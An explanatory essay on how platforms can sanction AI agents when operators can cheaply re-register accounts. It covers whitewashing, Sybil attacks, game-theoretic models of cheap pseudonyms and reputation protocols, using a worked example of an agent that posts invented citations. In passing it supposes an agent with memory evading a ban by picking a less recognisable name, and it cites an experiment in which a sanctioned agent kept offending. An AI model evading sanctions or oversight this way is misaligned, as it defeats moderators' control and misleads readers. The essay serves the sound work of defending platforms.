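# Sanctioning AI agents on shared platforms when new accounts are cheap

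## What a ban does, and why a new account can undo it

Moderators of forums, wikis, code repositories and other online platforms enforce rules by warning, slowing down, suspending or banning accounts. AI agents now operate some of these accounts. These are systems, most of them running on a language model, that read, post, vote or edit with little or no human approval of each step. Platforms can use the same penalties against agents, but whoever runs a banned agent can often register another account within seconds. Economists call this re-registration "whitewashing".

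Whether a sanction still works after that depends on what it excludes and who loses something because of it. A hypothetical example makes these two factors easier to distinguish.

### One agent, two accounts

Dana, a marketing consultant, runs an agent called Finch. Finch consists of a language model that Dana rents from an AI company, a page of standing instructions, and a small program on a server that connects the model to the web. The instructions are to write articles on home insurance for a shared knowledge base and to mention one of Dana's clients where that fits. Dana is Finch's *operator*, the person or organisation that runs an agent and can stop, change or replace it.

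Finch's program registers by sending the knowledge base a name and an email address. The platform opens account 4127 and sends back an API key, a long random string that the program must attach to every later request. The account number is an *identifier*, the label to which the platform attaches a history. The key is a *credential*, the secret that proves control of the identifier. Some systems use one string as both. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes a protocol for knowledge bases that agents write and review, in which the API key is itself the agent's identifier. The key cannot change, and the system can add to its history of votes, contributions and sanctions but cannot delete from it.

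In its first week Finch posts forty articles, and several cite studies that do not exist. A moderator warns the account, then limits it to two posts a day, and finally bans it. Each of these is a *sanction*, a restriction that a platform imposes on an account for breaking a rule. To impose the ban, the platform only sets a flag on account 4127, and its server then refuses every request that carries that account's key.

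The next morning, Dana sees the refusals in her log and registers again with another email address. She gets account 4391, a new key and an empty record. The model, instructions, server and client are the same, so Finch will probably keep inventing studies. An immutable identifier would not have stopped her, because it ties the record to the key without tying the key to her.

### What the ban reached

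The moderator may have wanted to be rid of any of four things, and the ban removed one of them.

| Possible target | In the example | Effect of banning the key |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Number 4127 and its record | Closed |
| Running copy of the agent | The process on Dana's server | Cut off until it has another key; free to work elsewhere |
| Model | The language model Dana rents | None |
| Operator | Dana | Loses one account and can open another |

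*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) similarly distinguishes between a trained model, a configured agent, a running process and the authority a person delegates to it, and warns that people who confuse these choose solutions that do not fit the problem.

A ban on the model would be far too broad, because other operators use it for purposes unrelated to Finch, and Dana could switch to a different model anyway. A ban on the running copy would be too narrow, because one configuration can run as thousands of processes at once. Otsuka and colleagues point out that nobody can guarantee a copy is the only one without binding it to particular hardware. The copy that broke the rule may also have stopped running before the moderator looks. AI Frontiers, describing a workshop's plan for agent identifiers, calls for a system that can handle agents that exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years.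 The remaining target is Dana, who decides whether there will be another Finch, but the platform has only two email addresses and no obvious reason to connect them.

A ban can also hit people who did nothing. According to Otsuka and colleagues, 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys. If Dana's firm had put Finch and a harmless proofreading agent on one key, the ban would have removed both. Older methods have the same fault. Ford and Strauss (2008) observed in *An Offline Foundation for Online Accountable Pseudonyms* that banning an IP address, the network address a user connects from, frequently shuts out other customers of the same internet provider. But many attackers work through other people's compromised machines, so they have many other addresses to use.

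Legal scholars face the same problem when they ask whom to hold liable for damage an agent does. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish "thin" identification, which ties an AI system's actions to a human principal, from "thick" identification, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals so that a penalty falls on the unit that misbehaved. They illustrate thick identification with identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a case where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will confess to what Betty did, and only a penalty on both will deter them. Dana's two accounts are like the twins in the second case, because an article promoting her client is worth about as much to her from 4391 as from 4127.

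Arbel and colleagues think the law will need thick identification because operators cannot foresee or supervise everything their agents do. They disagree with scholars who think the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings. Finding the human would help a lot in Finch's case, since Dana wrote the instructions and can change them, but it would help less with an agent whose careful operator didn't know what it was posting.

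### One account after another, or many at once

Dana escaped a record by using her accounts one after another. Suppose instead that she opens two hundred accounts in one afternoon and has them all vote for Finch's articles. That is a *Sybil attack*, in which one party runs many accounts to be counted as many participants.

The two abuses call for partly different defences. If a platform could enforce a limit of one live account per operator, Dana could no longer cast two hundred votes, but she could still return after every ban because the banned account would not count towards the limit. A platform could also make a long good record so valuable that nobody would want to abandon one. That discourages re-registration but does little to stop an operator who keeps her good account and adds many new ones. An operator can also combine the two abuses by opening spare accounts in advance and using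 them to replace those that moderators close.

### What a person loses and an agent may not

People can also re-register, but bans still work on many of them, partly because they come to value the record they have built. The auction site eBay let users change their names but carried their feedback over to the new name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) noted that anyone could get round this with a fresh email address. Sellers still guarded their records. One buyer told the researchers that, after a mishap with a sale, the seller sent him a cheque for more than the purchase price and asked him not to leave a negative comment.

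Brennan and Pettit (2004), in *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet*, argue that the desire for esteem disciplines behaviour online as it does elsewhere, even when people use pseudonyms. The effect is weaker under a pseudonym because its owner can drop it once it has a bad reputation. A wiki editor who loses her account to a ban after six years loses a name that other editors recognised, her connections with the people who answered her questions, and any extra rights her work had earned. She would need years to rebuild these. She also remembers the ban and may behave differently because of it.

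*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) calls these obstacles "identity friction". A person cannot easily change her body or relationships to avoid a penalty, but an agent can potentially clone itself and acquire new credentials. The paper compares this to a "phoenix company", a business that closes to escape its liabilities and starts again as a new firm.

Finch loses little of what the wiki editor lost. It has no friends on the knowledge base, and it can replace forty articles in a week. Many agents are *stateless*, meaning they keep no memory from one session to the next. Johnson concludes that an agent may be unaware of a sanction from the previous round unless the platform's own software enforces the restriction. Finch starts each session from the same page of instructions, so it won't learn from the ban to stop inventing sources unless Dana edits that page.

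Many agents are stateless, but far from all. OpenClaw, the open-source framework that *Agents of Chaos* examines, connects a language model to persistent memory, so an agent running on it could record that a platform had banned it and why. It might respond by checking its citations, or by picking a less recognisable name. An account can also be valuable to an operator even when it means nothing to the agent. If 4127 had spent a year earning the right to review other agents' work, Dana would have felt its loss.

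### Two costs with one name

Writers on this subject use "social cost" for two different things. One is the *social cost of re-registration*, the standing and relationships that a banned participant loses by starting again. Johnson uses this meaning when listing the "minimal social cost of banned identities" among the ways agents differ from human contributors. This cost is high for the wiki editor and close to nothing for Finch.

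The loss Friedman and Resnick describe falls on other people. Where people can easily take new names, any newcomer may be an old offender, so it makes sense to distrust all newcomers, and the honest ones suffer for it. They cite a press report about an online support group of some 400 parents of premature babies, which a girl had deceived for months. After she was found out, many parents stopped posting. Members agreed to give a coordinator enough information to confirm that they were parents of premature babies, and the atmosphere of suspicion put some newcomers off. The burden on these honest newcomers is the *newcomer cost*.

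A platform that makes operators lose more standing when they re-register will often make joining harder for newcomers too. It might put every new account on *probation*, a period with fewer rights or less influence, so that Dana has something to lose by starting again. But the platform cannot tell account 4391 from an honest operator's account registered the same morning, so both serve the probation.

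### Deterrence and containment

A sanction can work by *deterrence*, where the agent or its operator follows the rule to avoid the penalty. It can also work by *containment*, where a technical restriction limits the harm the agent can do, whether or not the agent responds to it. The limit of two posts a day on account 4127 was containment, because it would have held Finch to two posts even if neither Finch nor Dana had known about it.

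To deter, a penalty must also interfere with something the agent or its operator is pursuing, and one of them must know about it in time to act differently. Arbel and colleagues argue that capable agents can meet these conditions. They argue that an agent that adapts its plans to slow hardware or a missing tool should also adapt to a legal penalty, provided that the penalty affects its goals and it learns of the penalty while working. Experiments give some reason to doubt this. In the simulated society of *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), the agent that received nearly all the sanctions kept offending.

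Johnson's protocol is meant to work whether or not agents and operators respond to sanctions. Both can look up an account's sanction status, and at the higher levels of punishment the protocol notifies the operator, who can pause the agent and repair it. Visible escalation is supposed to deter attentive operators and agents with memory. For stateless agents and operators who ignore the notices, the same measures are meant to limit the harm, since rate limits slow it and suspended privileges restrict it directly.

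That division of labour is sensible, but re-registration weakens both parts of it. Deterrence fails because Dana can replace a banned account with a minute's work. Containment also fails if she abandons the restricted account, because a limit of two posts a day on 4127 does not apply to posts from 4391. Technical restrictions hold only if new accounts are hard to get or can do very little.

### Disposable names

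Ford and Strauss argued that accountability fails online because identities are disposable, though people usually blame anonymity. They thought that making Dana prove who she is, an obvious remedy, would address the wrong problem.

They ask the reader to picture a masquerade ball where nobody can be recognised and nobody may enter after the start. A guest named Bob breaks the rules. The organisers could unmask him in front of everyone, which would expose him to reprisals outside the ball, or they could throw him out with his mask on. Throwing him out is enough to protect the other guests and keeps him anonymous, but it works only because latecomers are barred. Otherwise, Bob could change his costume and walk back in.

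Applied to Finch, the argument means that the knowledge base only needs a way to link the request for account 4391 to the party that lost account 4127, and doesn't need Dana's name. This matters to people with good reasons for hiding who they are. Friedman and Resnick give the example of online support groups for people with AIDS, which could not function without some guarantee of anonymity.

The argument does not extend to compensation, which a ban does not provide. If Finch's false articles had led readers to buy worthless insurance, they would want someone they could sue. In an update on technical safeguards, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that an investigator in such cases has to find out which system did the harm and who had given it the authority to act. It describes the tools for doing so, including verifiable identities for agents and identifiers for single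 instances, as still at an early stage. A platform that only wants to keep Finch away needs less identifying information.

Even that shuts out innocent newcomers. To keep Bob out, the ball also turns away every guest whose train was late. A knowledge base that closed its registration page would keep Finch out in the same way, but it would also lose every honest agent that had not yet joined. Probation makes those agents wait, a deposit charges their operators, and identity checks reduce the operators' privacy. If the platform does none of this, its moderators will keep deleting invented studies and its readers will keep believing some of them. The platform therefore has to decide who should bear the burden of making a ban last.

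## Friedman and Resnick's model of cheap pseudonyms

Friedman and Resnick used game theory to calculate the minimum burden on honest newcomers. In their model, strangers meet repeatedly online and can change their names for free. Friedman and Resnick had people in mind, but they assumed only that players prefer higher payoffs to lower ones, which is also true of an operator such as Dana.

### The game

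The game has M players and goes on without end. In each period a random draw puts the players into pairs, and each player cooperates or defects without knowing what her partner will do. The payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, with the player's own payoff first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Player defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever her partner does. But each player gets 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. On Finch's knowledge base, an agent might cooperate by checking its citations and defect by inventing them.

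At the end of each period a fraction α of the players leave for reasons unrelated to the game, and the same number of new players arrive. A player therefore stays for 1/α periods on average, or ten periods if α is 0.1. She doesn't know when she will leave, and she values later payoffs as much as present ones. Everyone can see what every name has done. But a player can take a new name at the start of any period, and nobody can then tell her from a new arrival.

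Friedman and Resnick judge each outcome by the average payoff per player per period. This average is 1 if everyone always cooperates and 0 if everyone always defects.

### Fixed names and free names

If nobody can change names, a mild convention is enough to sustain cooperation. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who kept to the convention in the previous period, and they defect for one period against anyone who broke it. A player who breaks it gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next period if she is still in the game, so she has no expected gain from breaking it unless more than half the players leave each period. The convention also survives occasional mistakes.

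Punishing defectors no longer sustains cooperation when new names are free. A player can defect, take a new name, and meet partners who cooperate with her because she looks new. Dana did the same when she replaced account 4127 with 4391.

Collective punishment could in theory restore cooperation. If everyone agreed to defect forever after anyone's first defection, a defector could not escape punishment by taking a new name. But a single mistake would then end cooperation for good, and so would one malicious player who enjoyed the damage. Friedman and Resnick model mistakes as a small probability that a player does the opposite of what she intended. They also consider a more forgiving version, in which everyone goes back to cooperating after a while, but it fails in a large population because somebody makes a mistake in almost every period.

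### Paying dues

In the convention that does survive, newcomers "pay their dues". When a newcomer meets a veteran in good standing, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran sometimes defects. Veterans therefore lose by changing names, because they would be treated as newcomers again.

How often must veterans collect? If we ignore mistakes and take a very large population, the answer takes a few steps. A veteran who defects when she should cooperate gains 1. With probability 1 − α she is still there in the next period, now as a newcomer. If she meets a veteran who collects dues, she gets −1 instead of 1 and so loses 2. If she meets another newcomer, she loses only the chance to collect dues herself, which is worth 1. Since a fraction α of the players are newcomers, her average loss when dues are payable is 2(1 − α) + α, or 2 − α. The lowest collection probability q that deters her is therefore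 given by

q(1 − α)(2 − α) = 1.

With α at 0.1, q is about 0.58, so veterans exploit newcomers a little more than half the time.

Each time this happens, the pair gets 1 between them instead of 2. The average payoff across the population falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α). The loss is about 0.5% when 1% of players leave each period, 5.3% when 10% leave, and 14.3% when 25% leave. Higher turnover increases the loss because there are more newcomers to mistreat and because deterring a player who may soon leave takes a harsher threat.

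Friedman and Resnick prove their results for turnover below 30%. In the simplified formula above, q passes 1 when turnover reaches about 38%. Beyond that point, a single round of dues would not deter anyone, even if every veteran always collected. This could matter for AI agents if their accounts turn over faster than people's.

Punishing newcomers who have done nothing wrong seems wasteful, but the obvious improvements don't help much. Veterans could waive the dues after any period without a defection, but a large population hardly ever has such a period. They could also raise the dues after bad periods and lower them after good ones, so that offenders bore more of the burden. But Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone) does substantially better than dues.

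The proof rests on two ideas. First, in a large population where mistakes keep occurring, one more defection barely changes the total, so a player can ignore its effect on how everyone will treat newcomers next time. Veterans must therefore do better than newcomers by some minimum margin on average to deter her from defecting. Second, the most efficient way to create that margin is for veterans to defect against newcomers, because the veterans then receive part of what the newcomers lose.

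On eBay, new sellers paid their dues by accepting lower prices, which benefited buyers. Probation usually restricts what a new account can do, for example by limiting it to two posts a day, and nobody gains from the posts it can't make. Friedman and Resnick point out that "slow-start" schemes, in which newcomers play for low stakes until they have a reputation, are less efficient than dues for this reason. A platform may still prefer probation because it also limits the damage a bad newcomer can do, which their comparison doesn't include.

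Later writers have mostly accepted the result. For example, *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes dues as an inherent social cost when pseudonyms are cheap.

### Entry fees and one name per person

Friedman and Resnick offer two ways to avoid mistreating newcomers. One is to charge for each name. A player who has to pay for a new name has a reason to keep her current one, so others can trust her from the start. If the platform shares the fees among the existing players, the fees move money between players without reducing the total.

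The objection to entry fees is that people differ. Those who expect to stay briefly won't earn their fee back, and sharing out the money gives others a reason to stay after they have lost interest. If the platform keeps the money instead, a fee high enough to deter wealthy players from defecting shuts out poor ones. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which α is 0.1 and money matters a hundred times less to wealthy players than to poor ones. A wealthy player gains 1 by defecting, so the fee for a new name must be at least 100 units of money to offset that gain. For a poor player, a fee of 100 is ten times the payoff of about 10 that she can expect from her entire stay.

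The other remedy is a *once-in-a-lifetime identifier*. A trusted intermediary issues each person at most one identifier for a given "arena", such as a group of related forums. Players can still use ordinary names, but others defect against anyone who does, so in equilibrium nobody uses them. Newcomers with the identifier get full cooperation immediately, whether they are rich or poor.

The intermediary doesn't have to know who is behind which name. Friedman and Resnick explain the cryptography by analogy to an envelope lined with carbon paper. Alice writes her new name on a sheet, seals it in the envelope, and signs the outside with her real signature. The intermediary checks that she hasn't applied before and signs the envelope unopened, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the sheet. Alice takes out the sheet and shows it to the other players. She should wait before using the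 name, or the intermediary could guess that the newest name belongs to the latest applicant.

This works only if someone has already established that Alice is one person with one real signature. Even then, she can get a second name if a friend lets her use his. The intermediary also has a monopoly, because rivals would have to share their lists of applicants. Someone must also decide how wide an arena should be. In a wider arena, a ban reaches further, and so does the record of everything Alice has done under that name. Personhood credentials apply the same idea today.

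If a platform can link accounts to operators, it doesn't have to put every new account on probation. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests that sanctioned operators might be allowed to create new agents only on probation. Dana's next account would then be on probation, while honest operators could open new accounts without restriction.

### When a ban deters

Most platforms can't make that link, so they treat all new accounts alike. A simple condition shows when a ban will deter in that case. Let v be the daily value of an established account to its operator, v₀ the daily value of a new account on probation, T the length of probation in days, and c the price of a new account. An operator who loses her account and registers again the same day pays c, then earns v₀ instead of v for T days. After that she is back where she was. If she doesn't discount the future, the ban deters her when

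gain from the violation < c + T(v − v₀).

If, for illustration, v = 10, v₀ = 2 and T = 30, Dana would lose 30 × (10 − 2) = 240, plus c, from a ban. That prospect would stop her from committing a violation worth 200 to her, but not one worth 300 unless a new account cost more than 60.

The condition is optimistic for the platform because it assumes that moderators catch every violation and that the operator wants to come back. If moderators catch one violation in four, the expected loss is only 60 plus a quarter of c. An operator who already planned to leave the next week has little to lose.

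An honest newcomer also pays c and earns 2 a day instead of 10 for 30 days. Compared with a platform that trusted her at once, she loses 240 plus c, exactly what the offender loses. Suppose 1,000 honest newcomers and 10 returning offenders register in the same month:

| Illustrative case | Loss per account | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 honest newcomers | 240 + c | 240,000 + 1,000c |
| 10 returning offenders | 240 + c | 2,400 + 10c |

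Honest newcomers bear 99% of the burden. If the probation prevented ten violations and c were zero, each violation would have to do 24,000 of harm for the policy to break even. The break-even harm per violation falls to 1,200 if each offender would otherwise have returned and offended twenty times.

Changing T or c doesn't remove the problem, because an honest newcomer loses as much by registering once as an offender loses by registering again. To deter a violation worth 1,000, the platform has to make every newcomer lose more than 1,000. In Friedman and Resnick's game, the loss stays modest because a defection gains only 1, the same as a player gets from an ordinary round of cooperation. A platform where one violation is worth a month of honest activity has to impose a much larger loss on newcomers.

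A refundable deposit burdens honest newcomers less than a fee does, because they only go without the money for a time, while offenders forfeit all of it. Friedman and Resnick mention such deposits in a footnote, but prefer fees because a deposit requires a central authority to decide who has misbehaved. A platform with moderators already has that authority, though the moderators' mistakes would now cost people money.

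*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) examines a similar device for AI agents that sell services. In its model, an agent can work honestly for a fee, or it can take some of the money clients have entrusted to it and then either continue with a damaged reputation or start again under a new identity. The market can require a stake in proportion to the business the agent handles, and confiscate it if the agent cheats. The stake makes cheating less attractive, but it also makes honest work less profitable, because honest agents have to tie up their money too.

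Friedman and Resnick also show why the gain from a violation varies. A good reputation brings in more business, which makes the reputation worth keeping but also gives the agent more money it could steal. Suppose an agent could steal half of what it handles and earns a 5% fee for honest work. Ignoring any cost of starting again, cheating would bring in 45 more than honest work in a period when the agent handled 100, and 4,500 more when it handled 10,000. An operator might therefore run an honest agent for a year and cheat once, when the account is busiest.

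### Spare accounts

So far Dana has had one account at a time, like each player in Friedman and Resnick's game. But an agent's operator can easily hold several at once. Suppose that on the day Dana registered 4127, she also registered five spare accounts and had a small program post something harmless from each now and then. After 30 days, all six are established. When a moderator bans 4127, Dana gives Finch the key to one of the spares, and Finch is back at work within a minute.

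Dana has lost the price of one account and a little upkeep. She avoids the full 240 that an honest newcomer with one account still loses, because her spare served its probation while Finch was earning 10 a day from 4127. She can register another spare, which will serve its probation in the same way. If the spares earn anything while they wait, she may even make a net gain.

Waiting is a weak barrier because one day ages every account at once. Money and work don't stretch like that. Some illustrative requirements make the difference plain:

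| Requirement for each account | For one account | For 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Wait 30 days | 30 days | The same 30 days |
| Pay a fee of 20 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Do 10 hours of useful work | 10 hours | 1,000 hours |

Unlike waiting, work also benefits other members, as dues do. But work that takes a person ten hours may take an agent a few minutes of computing. Having to write thirty posts would hardly slow Dana down, though she might be slowed if established members had to accept thirty of her contributions. Those members would then have to read everything her spare accounts submit.

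Dana's spare accounts are useful only while moderators fail to connect them with 4127. If they all register from one server on one afternoon and write in the same style, a careful moderator could ban them all. Dana would then have to go through probation again, since she would have no aged account left.

Some offenders don't need an established account. If two false articles a day are worth more to Dana than the price of an account, she can use up a new account every day and never finish probation. Probation can work against offenders like her only by limiting what each new account can do. A longer probation wouldn't affect her, but a tighter limit would, because she would get less from each account.

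The condition also describes Dana's choice, not Finch's, so it tells us nothing if she never looks at her log.

### Douceur's result on extra identities

Dana's spares raise the older question of whether a system can tell that two accounts belong to different parties. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur of Microsoft Research studied this question for peer-to-peer systems, in which computers deal directly with one another without a central server. He proved that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one party can always present several identities, except under conditions that no large system could meet in practice.

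Without such an authority, two parties can directly prove that they are distinct only by doing something that one party could not do alone. A system could, for instance, require each identity to solve a computational puzzle. Douceur shows that a party with ρ times the computing power of the weakest legitimate participant can then pass as ρ participants. If the puzzle is easy enough for an honest newcomer with an old laptop, Dana's rented servers can solve it for many identities.

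That limit holds only if the system tests everyone at the same moment. Otherwise Dana can use the same machine to solve puzzles for one account after another, and Douceur proves that the number of identities she can obtain this way has no limit. An ordinary registration page has this weakness because it tests accounts whenever they arrive. Storage is a partial exception, because a system can require each identity to keep holding a large amount of data and check periodically that it does. But this also ties up most of the storage of honest participants.

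Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem either. If three accepted accounts are enough to admit another, an operator who controls three can admit as many as she likes.

A knowledge base run by a company has a central authority, so Douceur's proof doesn't apply to it. But the authority he describes guarantees that each identity belongs to a different party, while issuing account numbers and API keys guarantees only that the numbers and keys are different. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* makes this point about the many papers that recommend trusted certification. Certification is the only approach that could eliminate the attack completely, but the certifier must ensure that each party gets exactly one identity, and Douceur doesn't explain how.

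### Whitewashing in file-sharing networks

File-sharing networks were an early test of these ideas, because many of their users downloaded files without sharing any. *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems*, a survey by Feldman and Chuang, cites a measurement of the Gnutella network in 2000 which found that about 70% of users shared no files. A user whom others refused to serve could come back under a new name.

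In *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems*, Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2004) modelled a network that penalises every newcomer to deter whitewashing, in which users escape a bad reputation by opening new accounts. They found that the penalty significantly harms performance only when turnover is high. This fits Friedman and Resnick's formula, in which the loss also grows with turnover, although the two models are built differently. A platform whose agents rarely leave could therefore put newcomers on probation with little loss, while the same probation would severely disrupt a platform where most accounts last a week.

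*Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Feldman, Lai and colleagues, 2004) tests an alternative to a fixed penalty for newcomers. In its simulations, participants treated each stranger according to how recent strangers had behaved, so if most had cooperated, the next one got good service. This "adaptive stranger policy" nearly eliminated whitewashing without entry fees or centrally issued identities.

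Friedman and Resnick had shown that improvements like this one are negligible, but under different assumptions. They consider a very large population of players who work out their best strategy in advance. The simulations had 100 participants by default, who switched to whichever strategies they saw doing well, and only one in 10,000 left in a given round. In a small group, a few whitewashers noticeably worsen the treatment of the next stranger, who may be one of them under a new name. On a large platform, most of that harm would fall on other people. An operator who registered hundreds of bad accounts could also cause every honest newcomer who arrived that week to be treated badly.

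### Reputation rules that resist extra identities

A platform that can't stop Dana from opening two hundred accounts might still keep them from helping her by changing how it turns members' ratings of one another into reputation scores. The ratings can be drawn as a diagram with a dot for each account and an arrow for each rating. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, asked which scoring rules are "sybilproof", meaning that nobody can improve their standing by adding fake accounts.

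Their negative result is that no rule is sybilproof if it uses only the shape of the map and the strength of its arrows, and would give the same scores if all the accounts swapped names. This is because Dana can build a copy of the entire map out of fake accounts, with one of her own in the place of the most respected member. Such a rule must give that account the same score as the member it copies.

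On the positive side, Feldman and Chuang report that a rule can be sybilproof if it calculates reputation from the standpoint of one fixed account and meets certain other conditions. Some rules based on *maximum flow* qualify. They treat each arrow as a pipe whose width depends on how much good service one account has had from another. An account's reputation is the amount of water that can reach it from the judging account.

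Suppose a reader's account has had good service worth 5 from an editor, and the editor has had good service worth 3 from Finch. At most 3 units can flow from the reader to Finch. However much Dana's two hundred fake accounts praise each other, no more than 3 units can reach the group until someone outside it has had more good service from it. In simulations by Feldman, Lai and colleagues, a rule of this type kept cooperation going even when a third of the participants colluded. Its computing time grew with the cube of the number of participants, so the researchers also devised a faster but less effective version.

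Not all registries for AI agents apply this lesson. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain, where anyone can create an identity. Contracts based on it have been live since January 2026. *AgentValve* (2026) cites measurements by Xiong and colleagues, who found that ratings in these registries rarely come with evidence that any transaction took place, and that scores can be manipulated very cheaply. *AgentValve* proposes a limit on payments that works much like the pipes. An attacker can't get more total credit from honest agents by creating more identities.

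Under a sybilproof reputation rule, a banned operator can still return, but her new account starts with none of the old one's reputation. An honest newcomer starts in the same position. A new account can gain reputation only after an established member has dealt with it and been satisfied, so some established member has to risk dealing with a stranger first.

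## A protocol with permanent API-key identifiers: Johnson's Deliberative Curation

Johnson, an independent researcher, designed Deliberative Curation to organise how agents write and review a shared knowledge base. On such a platform, the member who risks trusting an unknown account is usually another agent. The system scores each agent's permanent API key on the agent's record and restricts the key if the agent breaks the rules. The platform can do this without knowing anything about the operator.

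### How a contribution gets in

An agent submits a *chunk*, a small self-contained piece of knowledge. If no reviewer objects within a set time, for example three hours, the chunk goes live. Johnson expects most chunks to take this "fast track". He chose it partly because language models tend to be sycophantic, agreeing too readily with others. The fast track doesn't ask for approval, so an agent that approves everything does no harm by approving. But such an agent never objects either, so the fast track depends on other agents to check the chunks.

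An objection leads to an optional discussion and then a vote, in which each reviewer chooses +1, 0 or −1. Chunks on sensitive topics, such as medicine, can also go to a vote. The system multiplies each vote by the reviewer's weight and adds up the results. With the settings Johnson used in his tests, a chunk needs a total of at least 0.6 and three or more reviewers to go live, and it fails at −0.3 or below. Anything in between goes to an arbiter, a trusted agent who judges whether the process was fair, not whether the chunk is true. Humans step in if someone contests the arbiter's decision.

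Reviewers can't see each other's votes until voting closes. In one version, called *commit-reveal*, each reviewer first submits a hash, a code computed from the vote, and reveals the vote later. The hash commits the reviewer to the vote without disclosing it.

If Finch submitted an article with an invented study, the article would go live after three hours unless a reviewer looked for the study and couldn't find it. Finch would need no votes or reputation, so the fast track would work as well for Dana's new account, 4391, as it had for the banned one.

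### Scores, trust and tiers

Reputation matters once agents vote. The first part of it is a *Beta reputation* score, which estimates how likely an agent is to do well next time from how often it has done well so far. With g good outcomes and b bad ones,

score = (g + 1) / (g + b + 2).

The extra 1 and 2 come from the *prior*, an assumption that every agent starts with one good and one bad outcome. Without it, a single good outcome would give a new agent a perfect score.

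In Johnson's simulation, a vote counts as good if it agrees with the weighted majority. The score therefore measures agreement with other reviewers, which reflects accuracy only to the extent that those reviewers are accurate. Influence also fades when an agent is inactive. This would make Dana's spare accounts harder to maintain, but it also penalises an honest agent whose operator switches it off for a month.

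The second part is *EigenTrust*, a method that Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks. It counts trust from a well-trusted account for more than trust from an unknown one. The calculation starts from a few *seed* accounts that the platform trusts in advance. In each round, every account passes most of its trust to the accounts it has rated well, and a fixed share of all trust returns to the seeds. The rounds continue until the numbers settle. In symbols, the new list of trust values is

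t′ = (1 − ε)Cᵀt + εp,

where t is the current list, C records how each account divides its trust among the others, p is the seeds' starting share, and ε is the fraction that returns to them.

Johnson argues that EigenTrust with seeds is sybilproof in Cheng and Friedman's sense, so extra accounts can't raise an agent's trust. A small example shows that this claim is too strong. The example has one seed, one honest editor and an agent called Finch, with ε set to 0.2. The seed gives 90% of its trust to the editor and 10% to Finch, and the editor gives all of its trust to the seed. Finch can also give all of its trust to the seed, or it can add a fake account and have the two accounts trust only each other.

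| | Seed | Editor | Finch | Fake account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finch trusts the seed | 0.556 | 0.400 | 0.044 | none |
| Finch and the fake account trust each other | 0.472 | 0.340 | 0.105 | 0.084 |

One fake account more than doubles Finch's trust, because trust that enters the pair circulates between them before it returns to the seed. But the pair's combined trust is 0.189, and adding 198 more fake accounts would not change the group's total unless an outsider trusted one of them. Johnson's weaker statement, that outside trust limits how much trust a group of fake accounts can hold, is correct.

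An agent's rights depend on its tier:

| Tier | Typical holder | Rights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | New account | Submit chunks and report urgent harm; minimum voting weight |
| 1 | Account with a record of good contributions | Object to chunks, review them and vote |
| 2 | Trusted contributor | Also dispute published chunks; may become an arbiter |

Tier 0 is a form of probation, and an account has to spend some time there as well as contribute to leave it. Each agent may file only a limited number of disputes per period, and Dana can't evade that limit with a new key because the tiers bar new keys from filing disputes. But any account may file an urgent report, and the penalty for an unfounded one is a loss of reputation, which means little to an operator who plans to discard the account.

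### What a permanent key does

Permanent identifiers matter most when a penalty comes late. If a successful dispute removes a chunk that reviewers had approved, everyone who voted for it receives a strong negative mark. Johnson's rule prevents an agent from escaping that mark by resetting its record, as long as its operator keeps using the same API key.

But permanent identifiers don't link 4391 to 4127, and they don't stop Dana from selling a key. A buyer would get the account's good score and Tier 2 rights, and the record would show an agent whose behaviour had changed.

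Dana also has a reason to abandon a bad key before any ban. Suppose Finch has had two good outcomes and eight bad ones, which gives it a score of 3/12, or 0.25. A fresh key starts at 1/2, so Dana can double Finch's score by registering again. Finch would need six good outcomes in a row to get back to 0.5 on the old key, while the same six on a new key would raise its score to 7/8, or 0.875.

Under this formula, any account with more bad outcomes than good ones can improve its score by starting again. Its operator loses the old account's tier and must wait in Tier 0. That deters operators whose agents have earned useful rights, but an agent with a score of 0.25 probably has few to lose. The agents most likely to keep their permanent record are therefore those that have behaved well.

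The platform could make new keys less attractive by changing the prior:

| Assumed outcomes at the start | Score of a new key | Score of Finch's old key | Good outcomes in a row that an honest newcomer needs to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 good, 1 bad | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 good, 3 bad | 0.25 | 0.21 | 2 |
| 1 good, 9 bad | 0.10 | 0.15 | 8 |

Only the harshest of these priors makes Dana worse off with a new key. It also starts every honest newcomer with a lower score than an agent that has failed eight times out of ten. This low starting score is a form of the burden on newcomers that Friedman and Resnick describe.

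### Leaked and lost keys

An agent sends its key with every request, so the key can leak through a log file, published code or a badly secured database. A badly secured database exposed keys on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Anyone who finds an agent's key can post and vote as that agent.

If the key is also the identifier, an operator whose key is stolen has two bad choices. She can keep the key and share the account with the thief, whose violations will go on her agent's record, or she can get a new key and lose the agent's history. With a new key, a careful operator starts again in Tier 0, just as a banned one does.

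Using the same string as identifier and credential also creates a conflict, because people need to see the identifier to know whose votes and contributions they are looking at, but the credential must stay secret. A platform could display a hash of the key instead, but that wouldn't help after the key leaked.

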